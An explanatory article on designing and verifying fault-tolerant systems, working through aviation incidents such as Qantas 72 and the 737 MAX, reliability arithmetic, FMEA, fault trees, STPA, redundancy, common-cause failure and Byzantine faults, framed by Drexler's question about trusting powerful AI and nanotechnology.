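# Designing fault-tolerant systems and verifying that they work, with applications to powerful AI and nanotechnology

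## Faults, failures and what it means to trust a machine

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working when some of its parts stop working properly. Engineers design it into flight controls, railway signals, nuclear plants and spacecraft, usually by including more parts than the task needs and a way to detect which part has gone wrong. Verification is checking that a design does what it should, through testing, inspection or mathematical proof. Fault-tolerant systems need verification because the extra parts and the logic that manages them can also contain mistakes.

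Much of the vocabulary goes back to a joint committee that two bodies of computer engineers formed in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, sets out this vocabulary and sorts the available methods into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults out of a system, and fault tolerance avoids failures despite the faults that get in. Fault removal reduces the number of faults, and fault forecasting estimates how many remain and what they are likely to do. Engineers use the first two to make a system dependable and the last two to justify believing that it is.

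### From a flipped bit to a dive

Suppose an airliner's autopilot is holding it at 30,000 feet. The flight computer stores the altitude in binary digits, or bits, one of which stands for 32,768 feet. At 30,000 feet that bit is 0. A high-energy particle strikes the memory chip and changes the bit to 1. The stored altitude jumps to 62,768 feet, and the autopilot, which is working correctly, puts the nose down to return to 30,000.

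The flipped bit is a *fault*, a defect or damage in a part. The wrong altitude in memory is an *error*, the incorrect internal state that the fault causes. The dive is a *failure*, wrong service that someone outside the system can observe. The three words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech, but engineers distinguish them because one need not lead to the next. A fresh reading from the altimeter may overwrite the wrong altitude before the autopilot uses it, or two other computers with the right altitude may outvote the faulty one. In either case, there was a fault and an error but no failure. Fault tolerance means deliberately designing a system to stop faults and errors from leading to failures.

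Where the chain ends depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A wrong command from a flight computer is a failure to the computer's maker, but to the aircraft's maker it is a fault in one component, which the rest of the aircraft may still contain. Avižienis and colleagues give the general rule that a component's failure is a fault in whatever larger system it belongs to, so the chain can start again one level up.

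A real accident followed much the same course. On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, pitched sharply down from 37,000 feet. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, traced the dive to one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which measure speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The unit had begun sending brief wrong values, or spikes. It transmits each measurement as a string of bits with a label for the quantity. The bit that represents 32,768 feet under the altitude label represents 45 degrees under the label for angle of attack. The first spike in angle of attack was 50.625 degrees, an absurd figure for an airliner in cruise, and its bits matched those of the altitude at that moment. The bits for 45 and 5.625 degrees represent 32,768 and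 4,096 feet under the altitude label, a total of 36,864 feet. The remaining 136 feet fall in bits too small for the flight recorder to have kept.

The unit's processor had probably put the wrong label on a correct number. The ATSB bases this conclusion mainly on the spikes in Mach number (speed relative to that of sound), 88% of which matched the altitude exactly. For angle of attack, it claims only a possible relationship. The cause of the processor's error remains unknown. The investigators considered a particle strike but did not find enough evidence to decide.

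The other two units worked normally throughout, so the aircraft had enough good data to ignore the faulty one. The flight control computers compared all three values for angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those strayed far from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well, except when a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. That happened on flight 72, and the computers commanded a dive. The command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

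### Physical faults and design faults

The Flight 72 accident required two weaknesses at once. Something disturbed the processor of one unit on one aircraft, but the 1.2-second gap was in the design of the flight control software, so it was present on every aircraft that used that software.

A *physical fault* is damage or wear in hardware, such as a broken wire or a bit flipped by radiation. A *design fault* is a mistake in the specification, the design or the program, and every identical copy contains it. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, that "software does not physically fail as hardware does." A program's faults are there from the first day and stay until somebody finds and corrects them.

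Spare copies help against physical faults because damage tends to strike one copy at a time. Suppose a computer has a one in ten thousand chance of breaking down in any given hour. If two such computers fail independently, the chance that both break down in the same hour is one in a hundred million. Now suppose the fault is a software bug that gives a wrong answer for a certain combination of inputs, and that this combination turns up once in ten thousand hours. Two computers running the same program on the same inputs will both give the same wrong answer. The chance of a double failure in any given hour is still one in ten thousand, and comparing the two outputs will not reveal the error.

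Avižienis and colleagues note that some design faults are elusive, appearing only under a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. A program can often get past these by returning to an earlier state and trying again. If a design fault reappears with the same inputs, repetition is useless, and the channels have to differ in design. Physical faults are not always independent either. A burst of electromagnetic radiation can disturb several components together. Engineers call the failure of supposedly separate parts from one shared cause *common-cause failure*.

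The two kinds of fault can also combine, as they may have done on JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 that pitched down over the Gulf of Mexico on 30 October 2025. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of accident records. According to the French investigation bureau's notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the event lasted four to five seconds and likely occurred during a switchover between the computers that move the elevators and ailerons. Four weeks after the flight, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked operators to install protection at once. AirInsight reported that the weakness was limited to one type of computer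 running one version of its software. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets might need the fix.

The cause is not settled. STCE's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian centre for research on the Sun and its effects, treats radiation as the known trigger. The NTSB is more cautious. Its text lists the software design as a possible contributing factor, does not mention radiation, and describes the investigation as ongoing. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* dates the board's preliminary report to 29 January 2026. If Airbus is right, radiation could corrupt the data in one aircraft at a time, but thousands of aircraft shared the design that let corrupt data reach the controls.

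### Failure rates

The *failure rate* of a part, usually written λ, is the number of failures to expect per hour of operation. The simplest model assumes that λ stays constant, so that a part with ten years of service is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Cut a period of t hours into many short steps. The chance of surviving each step is slightly less than one, and the chance of surviving them all is the product of these numbers, which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get shorter. The probability of a failure within t hours is therefore

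P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

which for small values is very nearly λt. This is the exponential model. Under it the *mean time to failure*, the average wait until a part fails, is simply 1/λ.

Aviation's usual figure for the most dangerous failures is one in a billion per hour, or λ = 10⁻⁹. The mean time to failure is then a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The figure describes the risk during an aircraft's working life, which is far shorter. Ten thousand such systems in continuous use would produce one failure about every 11 years. Under the exponential model, 63% of parts fail before their mean time to failure, and a part may fail on its first day. Butler and Finelli reserve the word *ultrareliability* for rates below one in ten million per hour, and *ultra-high reliability* has the same meaning here.

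Software gives either a right or a wrong answer for any input, but Butler and Finelli argue that it can still have a failure rate because its inputs are random. An aircraft meets situations that nobody can predict in detail, and a program with a design fault fails when one of them produces an input that triggers the fault. If each input has a small chance p of doing so, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the same formula holds with λ = Kp. To keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight down to one in a billion, a program that reads its inputs ten times a second can give a wrong answer on no more than about 3 in 10^15 inputs.

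All this assumes that p and λ stay constant, but they can change. Rates estimated from service are also often rough because the events are rare. The data-spike problem behind flight 72 occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, or roughly once in 43 million hours. The dive was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours.

### Reliability, safety and the option of stopping

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A system can have one without the other. A train that will not start is safe but unreliable. A heater that works for twenty years and then burns the house down was reliable all that time, but it was never safe. Improving one can also worsen the other. For example, a train that brakes at every doubtful signal will harm fewer people but arrive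 late more often.

Railways can make that trade because a train has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can stop or wait without causing harm. When a system has a safe state, its designer can settle for detecting trouble and halting. Engineers call a system fail-stop if its only failures, to an acceptable extent, are halts, and fail-safe if all its failures are minor. An aircraft at 37,000 feet has no safe state. Its flight controls must keep working through a fault, which is much harder because the system must detect the fault and also have a correct substitute for whatever failed.

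Even there, individual parts can often stop. When the unit on flight 72 went wrong, it flagged its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid, so other systems could disregard them. But it labelled its air data, including angle of attack, as valid even when the values were false, and that did the damage. If it had sent nothing, the aircraft would have lost little, because two good units were still running. Designers therefore consider how a part fails as well as how often.

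### Two questions about a specification

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. *Verification* means checking whether the system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking whether the specification itself is right.

A level crossing's specification might require the barrier to close when a train comes within 500 metres, and an engineer might prove that it always does. If the railway then introduces expresses that run at 200 kilometres an hour, they will cover that distance in nine seconds, too little time for a lorry to clear the tracks. The barrier still meets its specification, but people are in danger. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, and because such faults occur, they define failure by what the system is for rather than by its specification. They concede that this leaves room for dispute, since people may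 recognise a specification fault only after the harm and then disagree about whether the machine failed.

Flight 72 closely resembles the example. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in the early 1990s all missed the 1.2-second gap. The weakness was in the algorithm, so the program would presumably have passed a check that it implemented the algorithm correctly. The data unit also met the manufacturer's requirements for reliability and for undetected failures. The ATSB found that one dive in 28 million flight hours was within the range the certification rules allowed for an event that severe.

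### Trust, and Drexler's claim

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". One system depends on another to the extent that the other's failures can harm it, and trusts the other to the extent that it makes no provision for those failures. This trust may be deliberate, "unthinking", or even unwilling, as when there is no alternative. The A330's flight computers had a provision against a single spike but none against a second one 1.2 seconds later, so in that case the aircraft trusted one box completely, though no engineer had decided that it should. Trust can be unjustified, and they call a system dependable only if its service "can justifiably be trusted".

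In most of engineering, the justification for trusting a machine comes partly from past accidents. Airbus redesigned its algorithm after Qantas flight 72, which made the rest of the fleet safer. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who made molecular nanotechnology widely known, argued in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) that engineers can't learn this way with powerful AI and self-copying molecular machines, because no serious accident is acceptable. He also argued that trustworthy hardware and software are possible in principle, and supported this with a calculation about a bridge with redundant parts. Testing his claim means asking whether engineers can build systems that contain their own faults, including design faults, well enough to prevent even a first serious accident. It also means asking whether anyone could know this before switching such a system on, since calculations about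 redundancy hold only for safeguards that fail independently.

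## Setting a reliability target and finding the ways to fail

Before designers add spare parts to a system, they have to decide how often it may fail, and then work out what could make it fail. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure came from the first step.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when British aviation authorities were setting standards for Concorde. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, explains their reasoning. Airliners had about one severe accident per million hours of flight, and the authorities estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should together cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours.

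That total was hard to use. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European version of the guidance, nobody could say whether a design met it before analysing every system on the aircraft. The British authorities therefore assumed that an airliner has at most a hundred *failure conditions* that would be catastrophic, such as the loss of all pitch control, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

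The figure of one hundred was assumed without a count. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended accident rate. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable record, but says that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

The FAA also requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. It counts any set of failures that can't be shown to be independent as a single failure. For example, if a manufacturer can't show that two hydraulic pumps fail independently, the FAA treats the loss of both as one failure.

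Less severe conditions have looser limits. A *major* condition significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours. A *hazardous* one may seriously injure or kill a few people, or overload the crew so badly that they cannot be relied on, and its limit is about once in ten million hours.

The target for a condition then sets a requirement for each part. Suppose a catastrophe requires a backup unit to fail unnoticed and the main unit to fail later. The FAA accepts the hidden failure if its hourly rate, multiplied by the hours between checks, is no more than 1/1000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours must therefore be checked at least every 100 hours. The main unit may fail no more than once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ gives the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

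### Safety integrity levels

Many other industries use IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for electronic safety systems. It applies to safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high, and assigns each a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function expected to act at most once a year, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the level limits dangerous failures per hour.

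| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Omron, a maker of control equipment, explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* how to choose a safety integrity level (SIL) for a function that rarely has to act. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate one burst every 20,000 years. The relief valve can then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls within SIL 3.

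For functions that act continuously, Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* describes how to divide the limit among the parts. Engineers add the failure rates along the chain, and the sum must stay within the limit for the target level. A sensor at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a controller at 1 × 10⁻⁸ and a valve at 4 × 10⁻⁸ add up to 8 × 10⁻⁸, which satisfies SIL 3. With a valve at 7 × 10⁻⁸, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the function meets only SIL 2.

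Aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition falls at the strict end of SIL 4. Aviation derived that limit from the accident record of all airliners, whereas a user of IEC 61508 starts from how often danger arises in one plant and how much risk is tolerable there.

Both schemes are awkward to apply to software. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) points out that a program must meet the reliability requirement of the safety function it carries out, yet IEC 61508 doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that it does. The standard recommends development methods instead. The FAA also relies on disciplined development when a system is too complex to test exhaustively.

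The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. A draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the SIL targets and clarifies how the standard's scope relates to artificial intelligence, human factors and security. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

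### Failure modes and effects analysis

Suppose a chemical reactor overheats unless coolant flows through it. Two pumps push the coolant through one shared valve, and either pump is enough by itself. In a *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), an engineer lists each part and the ways it can fail, then works out how each failure would affect the whole system.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the reactor | How the operators would know |
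|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Stops | None, as pump B supplies the full flow | Pump alarm |
| Alarm on pump A | Stays silent | None, but pump A can now stop unnoticed | Only by testing the alarm |
| Shared valve | Sticks shut | All cooling lost | Temperature rises |
| Temperature gauge | Reads too low | Operators see no reason to act | Comparison with a second gauge |

The second row describes a hidden failure of the kind that needs regular checks. The third shows that one stuck valve can make both pumps useless. Engineers have to list a part's failure modes separately because their effects can differ greatly. On Qantas flight 72, for instance, false data did far more harm than no data would have.

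FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations, and it is only as complete as its list of failure modes. The FAA says that listing every failure of every component is not feasible for modern microcircuits, so engineers often analyse failures of functions instead, such as "loss of command signal". The agency warns that engineers typically evaluate only the dominant modes and can miss an obscure one, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to catch it.

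### A fault tree and a shared power supply

A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction, from the event to avoid, here the loss of all cooling, back to its possible causes. It connects the causes with OR gates, which require only one of their inputs to happen, and AND gates, which require all of them. In the reactor, cooling fails if the valve sticks shut OR (pump A stops AND pump B stops).

Suppose each pump has its own power supply. During one batch, a pump has a 0.0009 chance of breaking down and a 0.0001 chance of losing power, or about 0.001 in total. The valve has a one in ten million chance of sticking. If the pumps fail independently, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities. The OR gate adds its inputs, which slightly overstates the result because it counts twice the cases where both happen, but the difference is negligible for rare events. The chance of losing all cooling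 is therefore

0.001 × 0.001 + 0.0000001 = 0.0000011,

or about one batch in 900,000.

Now connect both pumps to one power supply, as reliable as each of the old ones. Losing it stops both pumps at once, so it goes directly under the OR gate:

0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 + 0.0000001 ≈ 0.000101.

Cooling now fails in about one batch in 9,900, 92 times as often as before. Each pump is still as reliable as it was, so the change would not appear in either pump's records. But the chance that pump B is out when pump A is out rises from one in a thousand to about one in ten. A third pump on the same supply would reduce cooling failures by less than 1%.

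The probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B *given A*. Multiplying their separate probabilities is correct only if A does not make B more likely. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes in three ways. They check what is installed close together in each zone of the aircraft, what an outside event such as a bird strike or burst tyre could hit, and which mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance could affect several parts at once. If they miss a shared cause, it will not appear in the tree and the calculated probability will be too low.

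### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a falsely high angle of attack.

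Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed its handling at high angles of attack. MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In its final report of October 2019, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the sensor MCAS was using on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it.

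Boeing classified a wrong activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major condition, because it assumed that pilots would notice and correct it. The rules allow a single failure to cause a major condition, so MCAS was allowed to rely on one sensor. According to the Indonesian report, the classification also meant Boeing didn't have to examine the condition with an FMEA and a fault tree.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, without simulating a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within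 four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic.

An engineer doing an FMEA of the sensor would have asked what happens when it reads too high, and a complete answer would have listed the MCAS commands and all these warnings in the same row. A fault tree would have had an AND gate whose inputs were MCAS wrongly pushing the nose down and the pilots failing to stop it. If the sensor reads falsely high once in a million hours, reaching one catastrophic failure in a billion hours requires pilots to fail no more than once in a thousand such cases. But the false reading that activates MCAS also distracts and misleads the pilots, so the two inputs are not independent. The sensor plays the same role as the shared power supply in the reactor. If pilots may fail to respond, the condition is catastrophic, and the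 FAA's rule against single failures excludes a design with one sensor, however low the calculated probability.

### Leveson's systems-theoretic method

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* that FMEA and fault trees concentrate on failed parts, but accidents can happen when every part works. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its legs probably jolted as they unfolded, and the software treated the resulting sensor signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software had both worked as designed. Leveson treats safety as a control problem, and her method, *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), is a search for commands that would be dangerous even if every part worked. MCAS can illustrate the steps.

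The analyst first names the *losses* to prevent, such as deaths and the destruction of the aircraft, and then the *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is an aircraft descending when the pilots can't raise the nose.

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what information. The pilots and MCAS can both move the stabiliser. MCAS receives the angle of attack from one sensor, while the pilots rely on their instruments and the feel of the controls. The diagram can also include the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator. It would have shown that the pilots shared control of the stabiliser with a program that Boeing had left out of their manual.

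The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions* by asking when it would be dangerous to give each command, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it for too long. For MCAS, one unsafe control action is a nose-down command when the angle of attack is normal. Another is a nose-down command repeated until the pilots can no longer counteract it.

The last step is to write *causal scenarios* that explain how each unsafe action could happen. MCAS might give a nose-down command at a normal angle of attack because its only sensor is wrong. The pilots might not stop it because they don't know it exists, or because they are distracted by other warnings. Each scenario leads to a requirement, such as a limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares readings from both sensors, lets MCAS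 act only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

These requirements don't depend on why the sensor was wrong, which is useful because investigators still disagree about the cause on the Ethiopian aircraft. The US board blames a bird strike, and the Ethiopian investigators blame an electrical defect. But the right scenarios are much easier to write after two crashes than before, and an STPA analyst can overlook a scenario just as an FMEA analyst can overlook a failure mode. The MAX is also an imperfect example of Leveson's objection, since a sensor did fail. Her objection applies better to MCAS itself, which did what its specification required.

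George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who defends numerical risk analysis, conceded in a 2004 article, *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, that it handles software failures and design errors poorly. He argued that it is still worth doing because it covers thousands of accident sequences, including interactions that engineers would otherwise miss, but that no decision should be based on the numbers alone. Numbers also help engineers decide what to fix first and when to stop. STPA lists scenarios without probabilities, so it can't show whether a design meets a target like one in a billion.

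The FAA did make such a calculation for the MAX in December 2018, after the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. That was a strong reason to change the design, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

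The 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can respond in time, and to consider what happens if they don't. It follows a 2020 law, passed after the crashes, that called for clearer documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to assign a probability to crew error. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly.

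## Using redundant parts to survive physical faults

When no single part is reliable enough to meet a target, a designer can install several so that the system keeps working when some fail. In theory this can improve reliability enormously, but the actual gain depends on whether the parts fail independently and whether the system can identify which ones have failed.

### Two out of three

Suppose three identical computers work out the same command, and a voter passes on any value that at least two of them produce. Let r be the probability that one computer works throughout a flight. If the computers fail independently, all three work with probability r³. The probability that one particular computer fails while the other two work is r²(1 − r), and any of the three could be the one that fails. The arrangement as a whole therefore works with probability

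R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

With r = 0.99, R is 0.9997, so voting cuts the chance of failure from one in a hundred to about three in ten thousand. Voting reduces the chance of failure by a larger factor when the parts are more reliable. With r = 0.999, it falls from one in a thousand to three in a million.

Majority voting makes the system less reliable than a single computer when r is below the break-even point of 0.5, because if each computer is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. With r = 0.4, for example, R is only 0.352.

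Any part's chance of still working drops below one half if it stays in use long enough. Under the exponential model, a computer reaches that point after 69% of its mean time to failure. Without repair, three voting computers last on average only five-sixths as long as one, because any two failures among the three stop the system. But during the first hundredth of a computer's mean time to failure, voting reduces the chance of failure by a factor of more than thirty. Voting therefore suits short missions and systems in which somebody replaces failed parts.

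Engineers call this arrangement *triple modular redundancy*, and it is still a standard choice. For example, *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) adds redundant sensors and a simple vote to an open-source model of an airliner's flight controller, then analyses the effects of noisy and failed sensors.

The formula also assumes a perfect voter. At r = 0.99, a voter that failed on one flight in a thousand would cause three times as many system failures as the computers. The problem is more serious in molecular machines, whose voters may be no more reliable than the parts they check.

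### Standby spares and missed failures

A voting system runs three computers so that it can survive the loss of one. A standby system needs only two, a main unit and a spare, but it must detect when the main unit has failed and switch to the spare. One way to detect faults is to store extra check bits with each piece of data, so that a single flipped bit makes the data detectably inconsistent. Another is a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if a program stops sending regular signals. Designers can also run two processors side by side and compare their results.

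None of these methods catches everything. Engineers call the fraction of failures that a system detects and handles correctly its *coverage*, c. Let q be the probability that a unit fails during the flight. If the units fail independently, the arrangement fails when the main unit fails and either the system misses it or the spare is dead as well:

F = q(1 − c) + cq².

For q = 0.01 and perfect coverage, F is one in ten thousand, about a third of the figure for voting. With 95% coverage, F is about six in ten thousand, twice the figure for voting. The two arrangements are equally reliable at 98% coverage. Adding more spares hardly helps when coverage is poor, because at 95% missed failures alone contribute five in ten thousand, however many spares there are.

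A spare that runs all the time can take over at once, but it wears out like the main unit. One that stays switched off usually lasts longer, but it needs time to start and can fail unnoticed between tests.

NASA chose comparison for Orion, the spacecraft that carried a crew around the Moon in 2026. Orion has four flight control modules, each with two processors that run identical software in lockstep, according to HotHardware's *NASA Built A Computer For Artemis II That Can't Fail*. If a particle strike makes one processor miscalculate, the pair detects the error and the module stops transmitting. *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), which excerpts an article by Logan Kugler, calls this design "fail-silent". A Learning Day's *Artemis II fault tolerance* (2026) quotes a claim from the same article that Orion can lose three modules in 22 seconds and continue safely on the fourth.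 Comparison should have very high coverage for faults that strike one processor, but it has no coverage for design faults, because both processors share them.

### Drexler's bridge

A system with spare parts lasts much longer if someone replaces the parts that fail. Drexler made this point in *Engines of Creation* with the example of a suspension bridge that needs five cables to stay up. Each cable breaks about once a year, and one crew can replace a broken cable in a day. If the bridge has only five cables, it falls when the first one breaks, after 73 days on average.

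With a sixth cable, one of the six breaks about every 61 days. The bridge then hangs from five cables for about a day, and the chance that one of those breaks before the crew finishes is about 5/365, or one in 73. The bridge therefore survives about 73 breaks, which takes about 12 years (73 × 61 days).

A bridge with ten cables falls when six are down at once. On any given day, the chance that a first cable breaks is 10/365. The chance that a second breaks before the crew has finished is about 9/365, then 8/365 for a third, and so on down to 5/365 for the sixth. The chance of a fatal run of breaks starting on any given day is therefore about

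10/365 × 9/365 × 8/365 × 7/365 × 6/365 × 5/365 ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹,

which is one collapse in about 40 million years. For fifteen cables the product has eleven factors, from 15/365 down to 5/365, and the bridge lasts about 800 trillion years, or nearly a quadrillion.

The web edition of Drexler's book notes that a reader complained about the arithmetic. The description does allow several answers, because the result depends heavily on how the repairs work. The calculation above assumes that a repair takes a day on average and that its length is as unpredictable as the timing of the breaks. A repair that has already lasted ten hours then still has, on average, a full day to go. Occasionally a repair takes much longer than average, and broken cables accumulate while they wait for it to finish.

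If every repair takes exactly 24 hours, the other five breaks must all happen within a day of the first, which is 120 times less likely, so ten cables last about 5 billion years. Giving each broken cable its own crew has nearly the same effect. If the crew instead replaces all of the day's broken cables at midnight, the cables last 31 billion years.

| Cables | No repair | One crew, a day per repair on average | One crew, exactly a day per repair | All repairs at midnight |
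|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 months | 12 years | 12 years | 24 years |
| 10 | 10 months | 40 million years | 5 billion years | 31 billion years |
| 15 | 15 months | 800 trillion years | 3 × 10²¹ years | 3 × 10²² years |

Extra cables achieve little by themselves, as the first column shows. Without a crew, tripling the number of cables from five to fifteen extends the bridge's life from 73 days to 15 months. Nearly all the benefit comes from replacing each broken cable before several more break.

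The lifetimes in every column also depend on the assumption that a cable is no more likely to break after its neighbours have broken. On a real bridge, the remaining cables would carry more weight and break sooner, so the long lifetimes would shrink.

### One event per century

Suppose that once a century, on average, an event such as an earthquake or a ship hitting a tower cuts every cable at once. The rates of the two kinds of collapse add, and the bridge's average lifetime is one divided by the total. For ten cables the total is 1/100 + 1/40,000,000 per year, so the bridge lasts about 100 years, and with fifteen cables it lasts about as long. The five additional cables, which had multiplied the bridge's life by nearly 20 million, now extend it by about two hours. The six-cable bridge's lifetime drops only from 12 years to 11, because individual cable failures were already its main danger.

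The choice of repair model no longer matters either, because the bridge falls after about a century whether its ten cables would otherwise last 40 million years or 31 billion.

Aircraft have had such events. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and began losing power from all four engines. The engines were separate, but they all took in the same air, as a fifth would have. The crew restarted them after leaving the cloud and landed safely. John Downer, who opens a paper with this incident, argues that regulators' reliance on redundancy involves ambiguities that make their predictions of its effects imperfect. The bridge shows how large the error can be when a calculation leaves out one rare event.

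### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often handle such events with the *beta-factor model*. It divides a part's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable all the similar parts at once, and β is the fraction of failures of the shared kind. If each of two redundant parts fails with probability q, the chance of losing both is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

For the two coolant pumps that share a power supply, β was 0.1, because the supply accounted for a tenth of each pump's chance of stopping. On the bridge, a cable breaks alone once a year and together with all the others once a century, so β is about 0.01.

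In the model, the system fails at least β times as often as a single part, however many copies a designer adds. If β is 1%, redundancy can make the system last at most about a hundred times as long as a single part, as it does on the bridge.

Engineers commonly assume that β is between 1% and 10%, which is far too high for aviation. If each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, β must be no more than one in 100,000 to keep shared failures below one in a billion hours. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 failures, or a billion hours of operation, to observe even one shared failure, so a designer can't practically measure β. The designer has to justify the value by searching for shared causes, as the FAA expects, and such a search can miss one.

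The model also makes the crude assumption that a shared cause disables every part, though a small fire might destroy only two of four computers. More detailed versions use separate fractions for double, triple and larger failures, but they need even more data on rare events.

### When a part sends different values to different computers

Voting can fail even when only one part is faulty. It relies on working computers giving the same output, which they do only if they start from the same input. If a faulty altimeter sends 30,000 feet to one computer, 20,000 to a second and 10,000 to a third, all three will calculate correctly but produce different commands, so no command will have a majority.

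*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave this kind of fault its name. It describes an army whose generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. Some generals may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. A *Byzantine fault* in a machine has the same effect without malice. For instance, a damaged transmitter may put out a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which some receivers read as 0 and others as 1. Connecting all the computers to the same wire therefore does not solve the problem.

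In the paper, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. The generals want a procedure which ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the order the commander sent if he is loyal. In a flight computer, the commander would be the altimeter and the lieutenants the computers that use its reading.

With three generals and one traitor, no procedure can guarantee both conditions. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports an order to retreat. If the commander is loyal and the second lieutenant is lying, the first lieutenant must attack, because the order came from a loyal commander. But the commander may instead be a traitor who sent two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey his order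 to retreat. When the commander is a traitor, two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things.

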